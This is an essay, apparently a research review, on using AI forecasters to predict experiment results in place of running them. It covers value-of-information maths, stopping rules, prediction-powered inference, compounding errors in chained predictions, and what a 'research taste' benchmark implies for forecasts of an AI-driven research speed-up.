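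Weitzman warns that the rule doesn't extend easily to parallel searches, projects that can be abandoned halfway, or boxes whose contents are related. AI experiments usually have all three features. However, Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation prices remain optimal in a large class of cases where opening one box can teach the searcher about the others.

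A more serious mismatch is that Weitzman's searcher may not take a box without opening it, which here would mean adopting a change without testing it. The economist Laura Doval attributes the rule's simplicity to this assumption. In the worked example at 80% confidence, suppose a perfect test reduces the payoff by 4 points. The reservation price is 10 − 4/0.8 = 5, which is above zero, so Weitzman's rule runs the test and gains 8 − 4 = 4 points on average. Adopting the change untested gains 5 on average, but the rule doesn't consider that option. The rule can therefore guide screening, but a team that is also considering substitution has to compare its result with that of acting on the forecast.

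### Deciding when to stop

Bayesian optimization, a common way of tuning a model automatically, fits a probabilistic model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next setting to try. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) applied Weitzman's reservation prices to this method, recalculating them after each result because the results for different settings are related.

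*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) turns the same idea into a rule for ending the search. When lower scores are better, the expected improvement from testing setting *x* is E[max(*y*\* − *f*(*x*), 0)], where *y*\* is the best score so far and *f*(*x*) is the unknown score of *x*. The search stops when no untried setting has an expected improvement greater than the cost of testing it.

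Suppose the best error rate so far is 10%, and the most promising setting is equally likely to reach 9.6% or 10.4%. Its expected improvement is 0.2 percentage points. To convert this to time, Xie and colleagues use the example of a user who would spend 1,000 seconds to gain one percentage point of accuracy. That user should spend at most 200 seconds on this setting, and should stop searching if a run takes ten minutes.

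They proved that, on average, the missed improvement and the running costs together are no greater under their rule than if the search had stopped after its first run. Several other rules failed to meet even this standard in their tests, mostly because those rules are designed to find the best possible setting regardless of cost. The new rule ranked among the best three of seven on 21 to 28 of 35 tuning tasks, depending on the cost of computing and how the program chose its settings. Random ranking would put it there on 15. But on two of three image recognition datasets, stopping after five runs without improvement did better.

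The rule's early estimates were unstable, so the researchers also didn't let it end a search in the first 20 runs. This minimum matters little for small models, but a team may never do 20 full runs of a large one. The rule also assumes that the program waits for every result it requests, and the researchers leave noisy results and parallel runs to future work.

### What the calculation leaves out

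All these calculations count only a result's value for the decision at hand, but the forecaster also learns from the result. Wang and colleagues found that records of past experiments improved predictions far more than longer reasoning did, so an experiment with no value for today's decision may improve many later ones. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should favour boxes that reveal something about the others, but could not turn this into a simple rule.

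The formula also averages only over the results that somebody has listed. If nobody thinks a coding model might start praising dictators, that outcome has no entry in *z* and adds nothing to the calculated value of the run. A graduate student in operations research, commenting on the essay *Value of Information* on the forum LessWrong, says that such calculations assume a "small world", in which the model of the problem is complete and unbiased. In research, listing the options is often harder than choosing between them. Raiffa and Schlaifer also acknowledged this, and treated deciding which options to analyse as a matter of intuition.

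A team could try to add a term for surprises. If one run in a thousand leads to an unexpected discovery worth 2,000 points, each run is worth an extra 2 points on average, more than the 90% test was worth at 80% confidence. Nobody knows either number, and both surely differ between routine tuning and a new training method, but a team can at least avoid treating the value of surprises as zero.

### Running a random share of the skipped experiments

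Running a random sample of the skipped experiments shows how often a forecaster's confident predictions are wrong. It is also a partial remedy here, because it adds to the forecaster's records and leaves some chance of finding what nobody predicted.

The value of such an audit depends on how many later decisions it can improve. Suppose running a test deducts 1 point, and outcomes the forecaster calls 95% likely happen only 80% of the time. A team that discovers this and starts testing gains 1.9 − 1 = 0.9 points per decision. If the team expects to make 5,000 similar decisions and puts the chance of this overconfidence at one in five, the discovery is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 5,000 = 900 points on average. With only 50 decisions ahead, it is worth 9 points. Audits are therefore much more useful to organisations whose agents make thousands of similar choices than to a researcher planning a few large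 runs.

When tests are imperfect, the team needs more audits to judge the forecaster. If the forecaster is right 95% of the time, a test that is right 90% of the time will disagree with it in 14% of cases, mostly because the test is wrong. If the forecaster is right 80% of the time, they will disagree in 26% of cases. The team needs roughly 60 audits to tell these two cases apart by the usual statistical standards. At 1 point each, the audits use about 60 points, which is little for the team with 5,000 decisions and far too much for the team with 50.

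Predictions to audit have to be chosen at random because a hand-picked sample can mislead. Researchers who check only the predictions they find odd will probably find a higher error rate than the rest have, and those who check only cheap runs learn little about the expensive ones. A team can still audit one in five of its important predictions and one in twenty of the others, as long as it counts each audited important prediction five times and each of the others twenty times when estimating the overall error rate.

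An audit is a weak way to catch surprises. A team that runs one in ten of its skipped experiments makes only about one in ten of the chance discoveries it would have made by running them all.

### Combining many predictions with a few real results

Audited runs can also correct the predictions that the team didn't test. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this, and the pollster who corrected simulated answers with 500 real interviews was using a simple form of it. To estimate an average, the method calculates

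(1/*N*) × Σ *f*(*x*_*j*) + (1/*n*) × Σ [*y*_*i* − *f*(*x*_*i*)].

The first sum covers the *N* experiments that nobody ran, and *f*(*x*_*j*) is the predicted result of each. The second covers the *n* experiments that the team ran, where *y*_*i* is the real result. *PERRY* (2025), which adapts the method to simulated data, explains that the first term uses the large number of predictions and the second removes their bias.

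Suppose a team wants to know whether a certain kind of change is worth trying by default. Its forecaster predicts an average gain of 1.2 points across 1,000 untested changes. The team tests 50 others, chosen at random from the same pool, and their real gains average 0.5 points less than predicted, so the team corrects its estimate to 0.7 points.

The squared standard error of this estimate is Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*y* − *f*)/*n*. Suppose the real gains have a standard deviation of 2 points and the forecaster, once its average bias is removed, is calibrated with an R² of 0.49. Then Var(*f*) is 1.96 and Var(*y* − *f*) is 2.04, so the standard error is √(1.96/1,000 + 2.04/50), or about 0.21. With the 50 runs alone it would be 0.28, and the team would need about 93 runs, nearly twice as many, to reach 0.21 without the forecaster.

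Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumptions about how the predictor works. Bad predictions can widen the margin of error but don't invalidate it. If the predictions vary as much as the results and are uncorrelated with them, *y* − *f* has twice the variance of *y*, and the team would do better to ignore the predictions. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, chosen automatically from the data, that moves the estimate between the ordinary average and the prediction-powered one.

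A team with few real results may have to use the same ones to train the forecaster and to correct it, which would make the forecaster's errors look too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) avoids this by dividing the results into, for example, ten parts and testing on each part a model trained on the other nine. In its tests, this gave narrower and more stable intervals than using one group of results for training and another for correction.

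*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many real runs a team needs. It warns against counting predictions as real results. In the example, a team that did so would think it had 1,050 results and a standard error of 0.06, less than a third of the true standard error. Its estimate would still be almost half a point too high.

The method estimates averages and other summaries over many experiments, so a team can use it to learn whether a kind of change usually helps or how often its forecaster is wrong. It doesn't give the result of any particular experiment, so for a single change that would do serious damage if it failed, the team still has to weigh the forecast against the resources a test would take.

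## What happens when several predicted results are built on one another?

In an earlier example, a team accepted predictions for the first four stages of a project, ran only the fifth, and finished in one day instead of five. If each prediction has a 90% chance of being right, all four are right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). In the other 34% of cases, the fifth run tests a design based on at least one wrong prediction. The time a team can save therefore depends on how many predictions it can safely accept in a row and on what it learns when one of them is wrong.

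### When a failed test reveals nothing

A simple model shows how quickly errors compound. It is an illustration, not a published result, and it makes these assumptions:

- Each prediction is right with probability *p*, independently of the others.
- The team assumes *k* results in a row, then runs one experiment that succeeds only if all *k* were right.
- If the experiment fails, the team can't tell which prediction was wrong. It goes back to its last confirmed result and tries again with new predictions, which are just as accurate.
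- Every experiment takes the same time, and predictions take no time.

Suppose a team predicts the results of *k* steps in a row, then tests the whole chain with one experiment. If each prediction is independently right with probability *p*, the experiment succeeds with probability *p*^*k*. A success confirms all *k* steps and a failure confirms none, so average progress per experiment is *k* × *p*^*k* steps. This is also the speed-up over a team that tests every step, which makes one step of progress per experiment. Longer chains confirm more steps when they succeed but succeed less often, and the best length is about 1/ln(1/*p*).

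| Accuracy of each prediction | Best chain length | Chance that the test succeeds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 36% | 0.72 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 34% | 1.03 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 41% | 1.64 |
| 0.82 | 5 | 37% | 1.85 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 39% | 3.49 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 38% | 7.17 |

When the chain of predictions is the best length, the speed-up is about 1/(*e* × ln(1/*p*)), where *e* is about 2.718 and *p* is the chance that each prediction is correct. This is above 1 only if *p* is above about 0.69, so a team with a less accurate forecaster is better off testing every step. Beyond that point, the speed-up rises steeply with *p*, and halving the error rate from 10% to 5% roughly doubles it.

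Even at the best length, more than half of the tests fail. A team that wants fewer failures can use shorter chains. At 90% accuracy, a chain of three succeeds 73% of the time and still gives a 2.2-fold speed-up.

If the final test fails by chance one time in ten even when every prediction was right, the threshold for *p* rises to about 0.72. A test that succeeds by chance is worse, because the team then treats a false result as confirmed.

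### When the team can find the first wrong prediction

Suppose the team has enough chips to start every run in the chain at once, designing each on the assumption that the predictions before it are right. When the runs finish, the team compares the real results with the predictions. It keeps every result up to and including the first one it predicted wrongly, and discards the rest.

The first run is always valid, the second is valid with probability *p*, the third with probability *p*², and so on. In the time of one run, *k* runs therefore give an average of

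1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*^(*k*−1) = (1 − *p*^*k*)/(1 − *p*)

valid results. As the chain gets longer, this approaches 1/(1 − *p*).

| Accuracy of each prediction | Speed-up with 5 runs at once | With 10 runs at once | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.80 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 20 |

This approach has no accuracy threshold, but it uses extra computing to save time. A team that starts ten runs at once discards an average of 3.5 of them if its predictions are 90% accurate, and 8 if they are 50% accurate. Without a forecaster, the team would need 1,023 runs to cover every path through ten steps with two possible outcomes each.

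Language models already generate text faster in this way. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next several words and a large model checks them all at once. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced the method, which made one large model two to three times faster without changing its output. *Sequoia* (2024), a paper on a later version, gives the expected number of words per check as (1 − *α*^(*γ*+1))/(1 − *α*), where *α* is the chance that the large model accepts a guess and *γ* is the number of guesses. The exponent is one higher than in the formula for research runs because the large model also supplies one word itself.

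Guessing also takes time, which reduces the speed-up. *Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives the speed-up as the expected number of words per check divided by *γc* + 1, where *γ* is the number of words guessed before each check and *c* is the time one guess takes as a share of the time of one check. At 90% accuracy with *c* = 0.05, the best speed-up is about 4.7, compared with a limit of 10 if guessing took no time. A forecast of a long training run takes a much smaller share of the run's time, so the time spent guessing matters mainly for short experiments.

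*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents that wait for replies from websites, tools or other models. An agent that predicts only one reply ahead can save at most half its time. One that keeps predicting saves a share *p*(1 − *b*/*a*) of its time over a long task, where *a* is the time a real reply takes and *b* is the time a prediction takes. When predictions are almost instant, this is again a speed-up of 1/(1 − *p*).

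Their measured savings were smaller. In chess games between language models, at least one of three guesses at the next move was right in 54.7% of cases. At that accuracy, looking one move ahead could reduce the total time by at most 35%, and it reduced it by 19.5%. A right guess saves little time if the next position is easy. The method also requires steps that an agent can undo, so a team could use it to start a training run early but not to release a model.

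A team without enough chips to run the whole chain can still look for the error after a joint test fails. Statisticians call this group testing, and *Nested Group Testing Procedures for Screening* (2021) traces it to Robert Dorfman's 1943 proposal for testing US Army recruits for syphilis. Suppose a team can check two predictions together or separately, and each is right with probability *p*. If the joint test fails, the team tests the first prediction alone. If that one is right, the second must be wrong, and otherwise the second needs its own test. This takes 3 − *p* − *p*² tests on average, or 1.29 at 90% accuracy. Separate tests always take two, so starting with a joint test saves tests on average only when *p* is above 0.618. *Revisiting nested group testing procedures* (2016) recounts Peter Ungar's 1960 proof that no scheme of joint tests beats separate tests below that accuracy.

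### Unequal steps, shared errors and useful confidence

Some results are much easier to predict than others. Suppose a forecaster is always right on 80% of steps and can only guess between two outcomes on the rest, so its average accuracy is 90%. If failed tests reveal nothing and the team can't tell the two kinds of step apart, its best speed-up is 3.5. If the forecaster's confidence shows which predictions are certain, the team can accept those and run only the other steps. It then waits for only one step in five, which gives a speed-up of 5, and none of its chains fail. Without that information, the forecaster would need to be about 93% accurate for the team to go as fast.

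Some guesses at the next word are much more likely to be accepted than others. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) examined 99,768 guesses and found that the chance of acceptance averaged 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is 0.50, so most guesses were nearly certain to be accepted or nearly certain to be rejected. Predictions of research results may not divide so clearly into these two groups.

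Errors can also be correlated. Suppose a forecaster is 98% accurate in half of a team's projects and 82% accurate in the other half. Averaged over all the projects, ten predictions in a row are right 48% of the time, compared with 35% if every prediction had a 90% chance of being right. But the successes are mostly in the easier projects. In the harder ones, all ten predictions are right only 14% of the time, so if the first chains in a project fail, the team should switch to shorter ones there.

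A false assumption behind all of the predictions is more damaging than an error in just one. If a forecaster wrongly assumes that an optimizer suits a model, its new predictions will probably repeat the mistake, and predicting again won't help. The team has to go back and test individual steps.

### What happens when learned models predict many steps ahead?

Model-based reinforcement learning provides evidence about long chains of predictions. A network learns to predict, for example, the state of a simulated robot after each movement. Researchers then feed each predicted state back into the network to get the next one, producing a sequence called a rollout.

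A prediction can be slightly wrong, and its error affects the predictions built on it. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most *ε* and multiplies the existing error by at most *L*. After *H* predictions, the error is at most *ε*(1 + *L* + … + *L*^(*H*−1)). With *ε* = 0.01 and *L* = 1.1, this limit is 0.16 after 10 predictions and 11.6 after 50. With *L* = 0.9, it never exceeds 0.1. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) found that the system being predicted affected the growth of errors more than the data or the training did.

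*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) used many short rollouts, or chains of predicted steps, each starting from a real recorded state. On a simulated hopping robot, lengthening the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate to learn from. On another simulated robot, training with short rollouts took 300,000 real steps to match what a leading method without a predictive model achieved in 3 million.

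Later work used the network's uncertainty to extend the rollouts. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained 100 networks and stopped a rollout when the networks' predictions differed more than they ever had on the real data. Their rollouts routinely lasted 64 to 512 steps, and stopping much earlier usually made the results worse. So a fixed limit on chain length can be unnecessarily short if the forecaster's uncertainty indicates where its predictions are unreliable.

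Language models can also predict several steps ahead in text-based worlds. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to predict what happens after each action. Agents planned inside the predicted world, and the researchers then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. In a household simulation, where 99.9% of single predictions were exactly right, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as those of agents that had worked in the real environment. In an online shop, where 79% of single predictions were exactly right, they succeeded 67% as often.

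One way to limit compounding errors is to predict the whole sequence at once. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, inserted a false fact into a model's description of a text-based world. The false fact persisted when the model worked one step at a time from its own predictions, but its effect faded when the model predicted the changes from all the planned actions together. This method requires the actions to be known in advance, though, and a research team usually chooses its next experiment after seeing the last result.

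These experiments don't show how many research results a team could safely predict in a row. A robot obeys the same physics at every step, and its network learns from many thousands of recorded movements. A research project has far fewer records, and each new design may change how the system behaves.

### Why published accuracies cannot be used for *p*

Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of a change for 82% of Bansal and colleagues' ideas. The first table gives a speed-up of 1.85 at that accuracy, but this doesn't mean Opus 5.5 could speed up research by that much.

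The *p* in these formulas is the chance that a prediction leads the team to the same next step as the real result would. Knowing that a change helps isn't enough if the next design depends on how much it helps. But a predicted score that is slightly wrong may still lead to the same next step.

The published test also gave the model a working program and its measured score for each prediction. In a chain, every prediction after the first starts from a program that nobody has run. Janner and colleagues found that their network's errors grew as the robot's behaviour moved away from the behaviour in the training data, and a research project deliberately moves away from its past experiments.

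Accuracy may also fall because teams build on the changes with the best predictions. The predictor that Lin and colleagues used to train an agent lost accuracy in this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns of the same problem when an agent plans inside a flawed model. Janner and colleagues saw little sign of this problem with short rollouts, which is another reason to return to real results often.

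A small drop in *p* greatly reduces the speed-up. If *p* fell from 82% on the published test to 72% in a chain, the speed-up would fall from 1.85 to 1.12. Researchers could measure *p* directly by taking a series of finished experiments, giving the forecaster its own earlier predictions in place of the real results, and counting how often its predictions lead to the same next decision as the real results.

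### The ceiling from unpredictable steps

Some waiting will remain however good the forecaster is. If predictions remove a share *f* of the waiting and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *f*), a rule known in computer science as Amdahl's law. Removing half of the waiting doubles the speed, and removing 90% multiplies it by ten.

How much a forecaster can speed up a project depends on the share of waiting time it removes, not the share of experiments it replaces. Suppose it can replace 90 of a project's 100 experiments, but the other ten are large training runs that account for half of the waiting. The project can then go at most twice as fast.

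Wrong predictions reduce the speed-up further. If a fraction *f* of the waiting is for predictable steps, and those steps go *s* times as fast, the whole project goes 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*) times as fast. When *f* is 80%, perfect predictions would make the project at most 5 times as fast. If predictions are 90% accurate and failed tests reveal nothing, *s* is 3.5 and the project goes only 2.3 times as fast.

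## What would better prediction do to the speed of AI research?

If AI systems took over AI research, they could think about each experiment far longer than people do, but the experiment would still take time to run. How much this delay matters is a central question in the debate about an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress keeps accelerating. People who consider one likely tend to think that very capable researchers could make do with far fewer experiments, while sceptics expect the experiments to limit how fast research can go.

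### Can thinking replace experiments?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the sceptical case early, in *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody, however intelligent, could work out how the human body functions by reading every paper on it, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Collecting that data takes time, since cells live at their own speed. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells.

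Kelly accepts that a very intelligent AI would speed up science. His examples come from biology and physics, where natural processes determine how long many experiments take, but a training run is a computation, so faster chips or more efficient methods can shorten it. His point about checking simulations also applies to AI research. When Lin and colleagues trained an agent on predicted results, they had to keep running real experiments because the agent drifted towards proposals that the predictor overrated.

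The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues the opposite in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* It concedes that some waiting is unavoidable but argues that a better thinker can reduce the number of tests needed.

One way to avoid waiting for an experiment is to notice that existing observations contain the answer. Einstein's theory of general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, so careful thinkers could tell that it was right before astronomers tested it during the eclipse of 1919. (The supplement gives the wait as eight years, but Einstein completed the theory in 1915, less than four years before the eclipse.) Another way is to build something that works if any of the ten best guesses is true. According to the supplement, engineers did this when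 they programmed GPS satellites with two clocks, only one of which used Einstein's theory.

Researchers can reasonably skip a test if they build for several possible results, because the test would not change their decision. This works best when covering another guess takes few extra resources. A training run can use only one learning-rate schedule, so covering ten guesses may take ten runs. That saves time but uses ten times as much computing as a single run, and the number of versions multiplies if later steps depend on earlier ones.

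The Einstein example is less helpful for AI research. Gravity follows the same law everywhere, so we can learn a lot from a few precise measurements. The effect of a change to a training method depends on the model, the data and the other training settings. Records of past experiments improved the predictions that Wang and colleagues tested, but the most useful records came from the same setting as the experiment being predicted, so somebody had to run many experiments there first.

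### How much more could researchers learn from the same chips?

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, while the supply of chips grew as usual. Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, but they disagreed widely about how much could be done within that constraint.

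| Researcher | Gain from better-designed experiments | Gain from smaller experiments | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% | 10 years' worth in 4 or 5 |
| 2 | Less than from removing all bugs | More than from removing all bugs | 5 years' worth in 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 to 4 times | 10 times | 60 years' worth in 3 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times | "Massively speeds things up" | 10 years' worth in 3 or 4 |
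| 5 | 10 to 15% | 15 to 20% | 10 years' worth in 1 or 2 |

The two middle columns refer to the experimental part of a project. One researcher expected little from better selection, because many people already choose experiments well and noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. This argument is good when all the options are close together but weaker otherwise, because noise limits predictions of single runs much more than predictions of a method's average result. Another researcher thought that a small share of experiments provides most of the value, in which case better selection could help a great deal.

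Five people from the interviewers' professional networks are a small and selective sample. The imagined copies were also no better at research than the people they replaced, so these estimates don't show what a forecaster better than any human could do.

Tom Davidson takes up that possibility in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts with a formula that economists use for output made from labour and capital. In AI research, let *L* be the amount of thinking, *K* the amount of computing and *Y* the speed of software progress, all equal to 1 today:

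*Y* = [½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

The number *ρ* describes how easily thinking can replace computing. If it is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. With *K* fixed at 1, *Y* then approaches (½)^(1/*ρ*), and more thinking cannot raise it above that limit.

| *ρ* | Highest possible speed, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |

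Epoch AI suggested −0.4, based on estimates from American manufacturing. Davidson thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. The manufacturing estimates measure what happens when a factory has more workers, not smarter ones. Smarter AI researchers could design more informative experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop them early, which has no clear equivalent in a washing machine factory. Better algorithms also let a team run more experiments on the same chips.

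A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, which stay expensive. Davidson answers that the world's capacity for such experiments fell over the previous ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, and yet algorithms kept improving. He estimates a 10 to 40% chance that better software will multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year, without new hardware. (Effective compute counts gains in software efficiency as if they were extra chips.)

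He also mentions an extreme case in which AI systems do a neural network's arithmetic "in their heads", so that thinking completely replaces the experiment. As he says, this isn't feasible. An AI that worked through every step of a training run would need far more chips than the run itself. A forecast saves time only if it skips nearly all of those steps and still gives the right answer.

### Is research too messy to forecast?

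Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, doubts that AI research consists mainly of problems with a clear score. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he responds to AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. He writes that researchers spend much of their time looking through data, building intuitions and starting large training runs on a hunch. AI systems are getting good at fast trial and error on narrow measures such as loss. Lambert values those improvements but doesn't think they lead anyone to attempt something like GPT-3 for the first time.

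He gives an example from Tülu 3, a project he worked on. The team found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that a team could not have reached by steadily improving a score.

A long comment below the essay replies that AI 2027 attributes the largest speed-ups to AI systems that are better than people at all of AI research, including the messy parts, rather than to better coding. It suggests that developers could train the judgement this requires, for example by having models forecast the results of training runs. There is some evidence that such training works. Fine-tuning by Wen and colleagues raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on pairs of published ideas from chance to 77%.

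That answers Lambert's doubts about judgement better than his point about luck. A trained forecaster might have predicted that the instruction data would help with mathematics, but only if someone had thought to ask whether it would.

### Research taste as a multiplier

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how fast research would go in the AI 2027 scenario, allowing for time spent waiting for experiments. It estimates that if every researcher worked 30 times as fast with the same chips, software would improve only about 7 times as fast. To go much faster, the researchers would have to learn more from each experiment.

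They call this skill research taste and treat it as a multiplier, so someone with twice the taste needs half as much experimental computing to make the same progress. Prediction is part of taste, because choosing the better of two experiments requires some idea of what each would show. Taste also includes coming up with experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

Estimates of the speed-up come mostly from judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight current or former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of theirs. The median answer implied that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its staff had the taste of its best researcher as it would if they all had the taste of its median researcher. The forecast then assumes that AI systems could exceed the best human by twice the gap between the median and best researchers. This multiplies the speed-up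 by 3.25², or about 10.6, raising it from an estimated 25-fold to about 250-fold. They also believe that experiment selection at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times better than the best human's, because they see no sharp drop in returns among top researchers.

They rightly reject using Amdahl's law to cap these speed-ups. The law's ceiling applies to a fixed list of experiments, but a better researcher would run different experiments. If better choices double the progress from each round of experiments, a project needs half as many rounds, even if no round gets shorter.

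But better prediction alone probably can't provide a thousandfold gain. Suppose the gains from a list of ideas follow a bell curve and a forecaster's predictions correlate with them at 0.5. By the √R² rule, its top choice gets half of the best available gain, so even a perfect forecaster would double the progress from each round. A much larger improvement requires better ideas on the list, or a few ideas worth vastly more than the rest. If one idea in 1,000 is worth 1,000 points and the others are worth 1 each, a random choice is worth about 2 points on average, while a perfect choice is worth 1,000, about 500 times as much.

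In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues replaced the earlier forecast with the AI Futures Model, which multiplies research taste by the number of experiments a company can run. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) acknowledges that only some of the model's values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

In this model, better taste can be enough to make progress accelerate. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that taste grows in proportion to *S*^*m* while the number of experiments stays fixed. Improvements also get harder to find, which divides the growth rate by *S*^*β*. The growth rate of *S* is then proportional to

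*S*^(*m* − *β*).

If *m* is larger than *β*, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. With a difference of 0.2, each takes 13% less time, so even an unlimited number of doublings would take less than eight times as long as the first. Physical limits would stop the doublings at some point. If *m* is smaller than *β* by 0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* describes this acceleration and also suggests that a researcher with enough taste would need no new experiments, because past ones would contain all the information needed for the next design. The multiplier doesn't imply this, because someone with 1,000 times the taste still needs a thousandth of the experiments, and those few results can expose a false belief. A researcher who runs none is using predictions as a substitute for experiments rather than to screen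 them.

### Measuring taste against human experts

Until October 2026, there was no direct measurement of research taste to use in such forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to measure the taste a researcher needs after choosing a problem. Its eight tasks range from selecting training data to protecting models against hostile prompts. The person or model being tested describes experiments and interprets the results. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code for everyone, which separates taste from programming skill.

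Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best attempt at each task as the human baseline. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. If the best expert needed all 40 permitted computing hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. If the model needed 40 hours to reach a score that the expert reached in 10, its multiplier is 0.25.

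Of the twenty models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This figure covers only seven tasks because the model refused one. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's multiplier, because results differ greatly between tasks.

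Progress was less dramatic when measured by final scores, which doubled relative to the expert's final score every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. To see how the two measures can differ, suppose an expert scores 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40.

| Model's lead over the expert at every point | Hours to reach 1.0 | Compute multiplier | Final score |
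|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 4 | 1.2 |

When progress is this slow towards the end, a small lead in score saves a lot of time. A team with a fixed target should look at the multiplier, but a team that wants the best model in a given time should look at the final score.

The models made this progress without inventing any new components. Among runs with a multiplier below 0.5, most of the classified entries only tuned a known recipe. Above 0.5, most combined several known methods. The experts didn't invent any components either, so the test gives no evidence that people were better at it. The test also doesn't show whether the trend would continue once useful combinations of known methods became scarce, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that it might slow.

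They also tested whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. They made Claude Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished sooner. The model began to record numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run in advance, and it searched the literature more widely. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, so there may have been no improvement.

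In another test, they hid the scoring rule on four tasks, since real research often has no clear measure of success. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks the drop isn't statistically significant, but it suggests that 2.3 is too high for less well-defined problems. But a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, so models might do considerably better with an equal budget.

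### What the new measurement does to the forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Model. The model relates taste to general ability, which they measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in this index. Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026 imply that taste doubles with about every 8 points.

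| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that better taste alone makes progress accelerate | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The extrapolations assume that the recent trend continues, that skills TasteVal doesn't measure (such as choosing problems) improve equally fast, and that taste grows as fast in frontier research as on small tasks with one chip. The first assumption alone is very strong, since two more years of doubling every three months would multiply taste by 256. The new data favour a faster takeoff but don't rule out Kokotajlo's original settings, because the 95% interval for the 4.6 points runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes his value of 8.

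They also used a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). In that model, AI progress can sustain itself without more hardware if research effort grows by about 17% with each point on the index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 9% from the speed-ups that companies report, but they leave research taste for later work. A doubling every 4.6 points makes experimental computing about 16% more productive per point. Adding this effect makes progress in the model self-sustaining for most values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better AI researchers, which is also uncertain.

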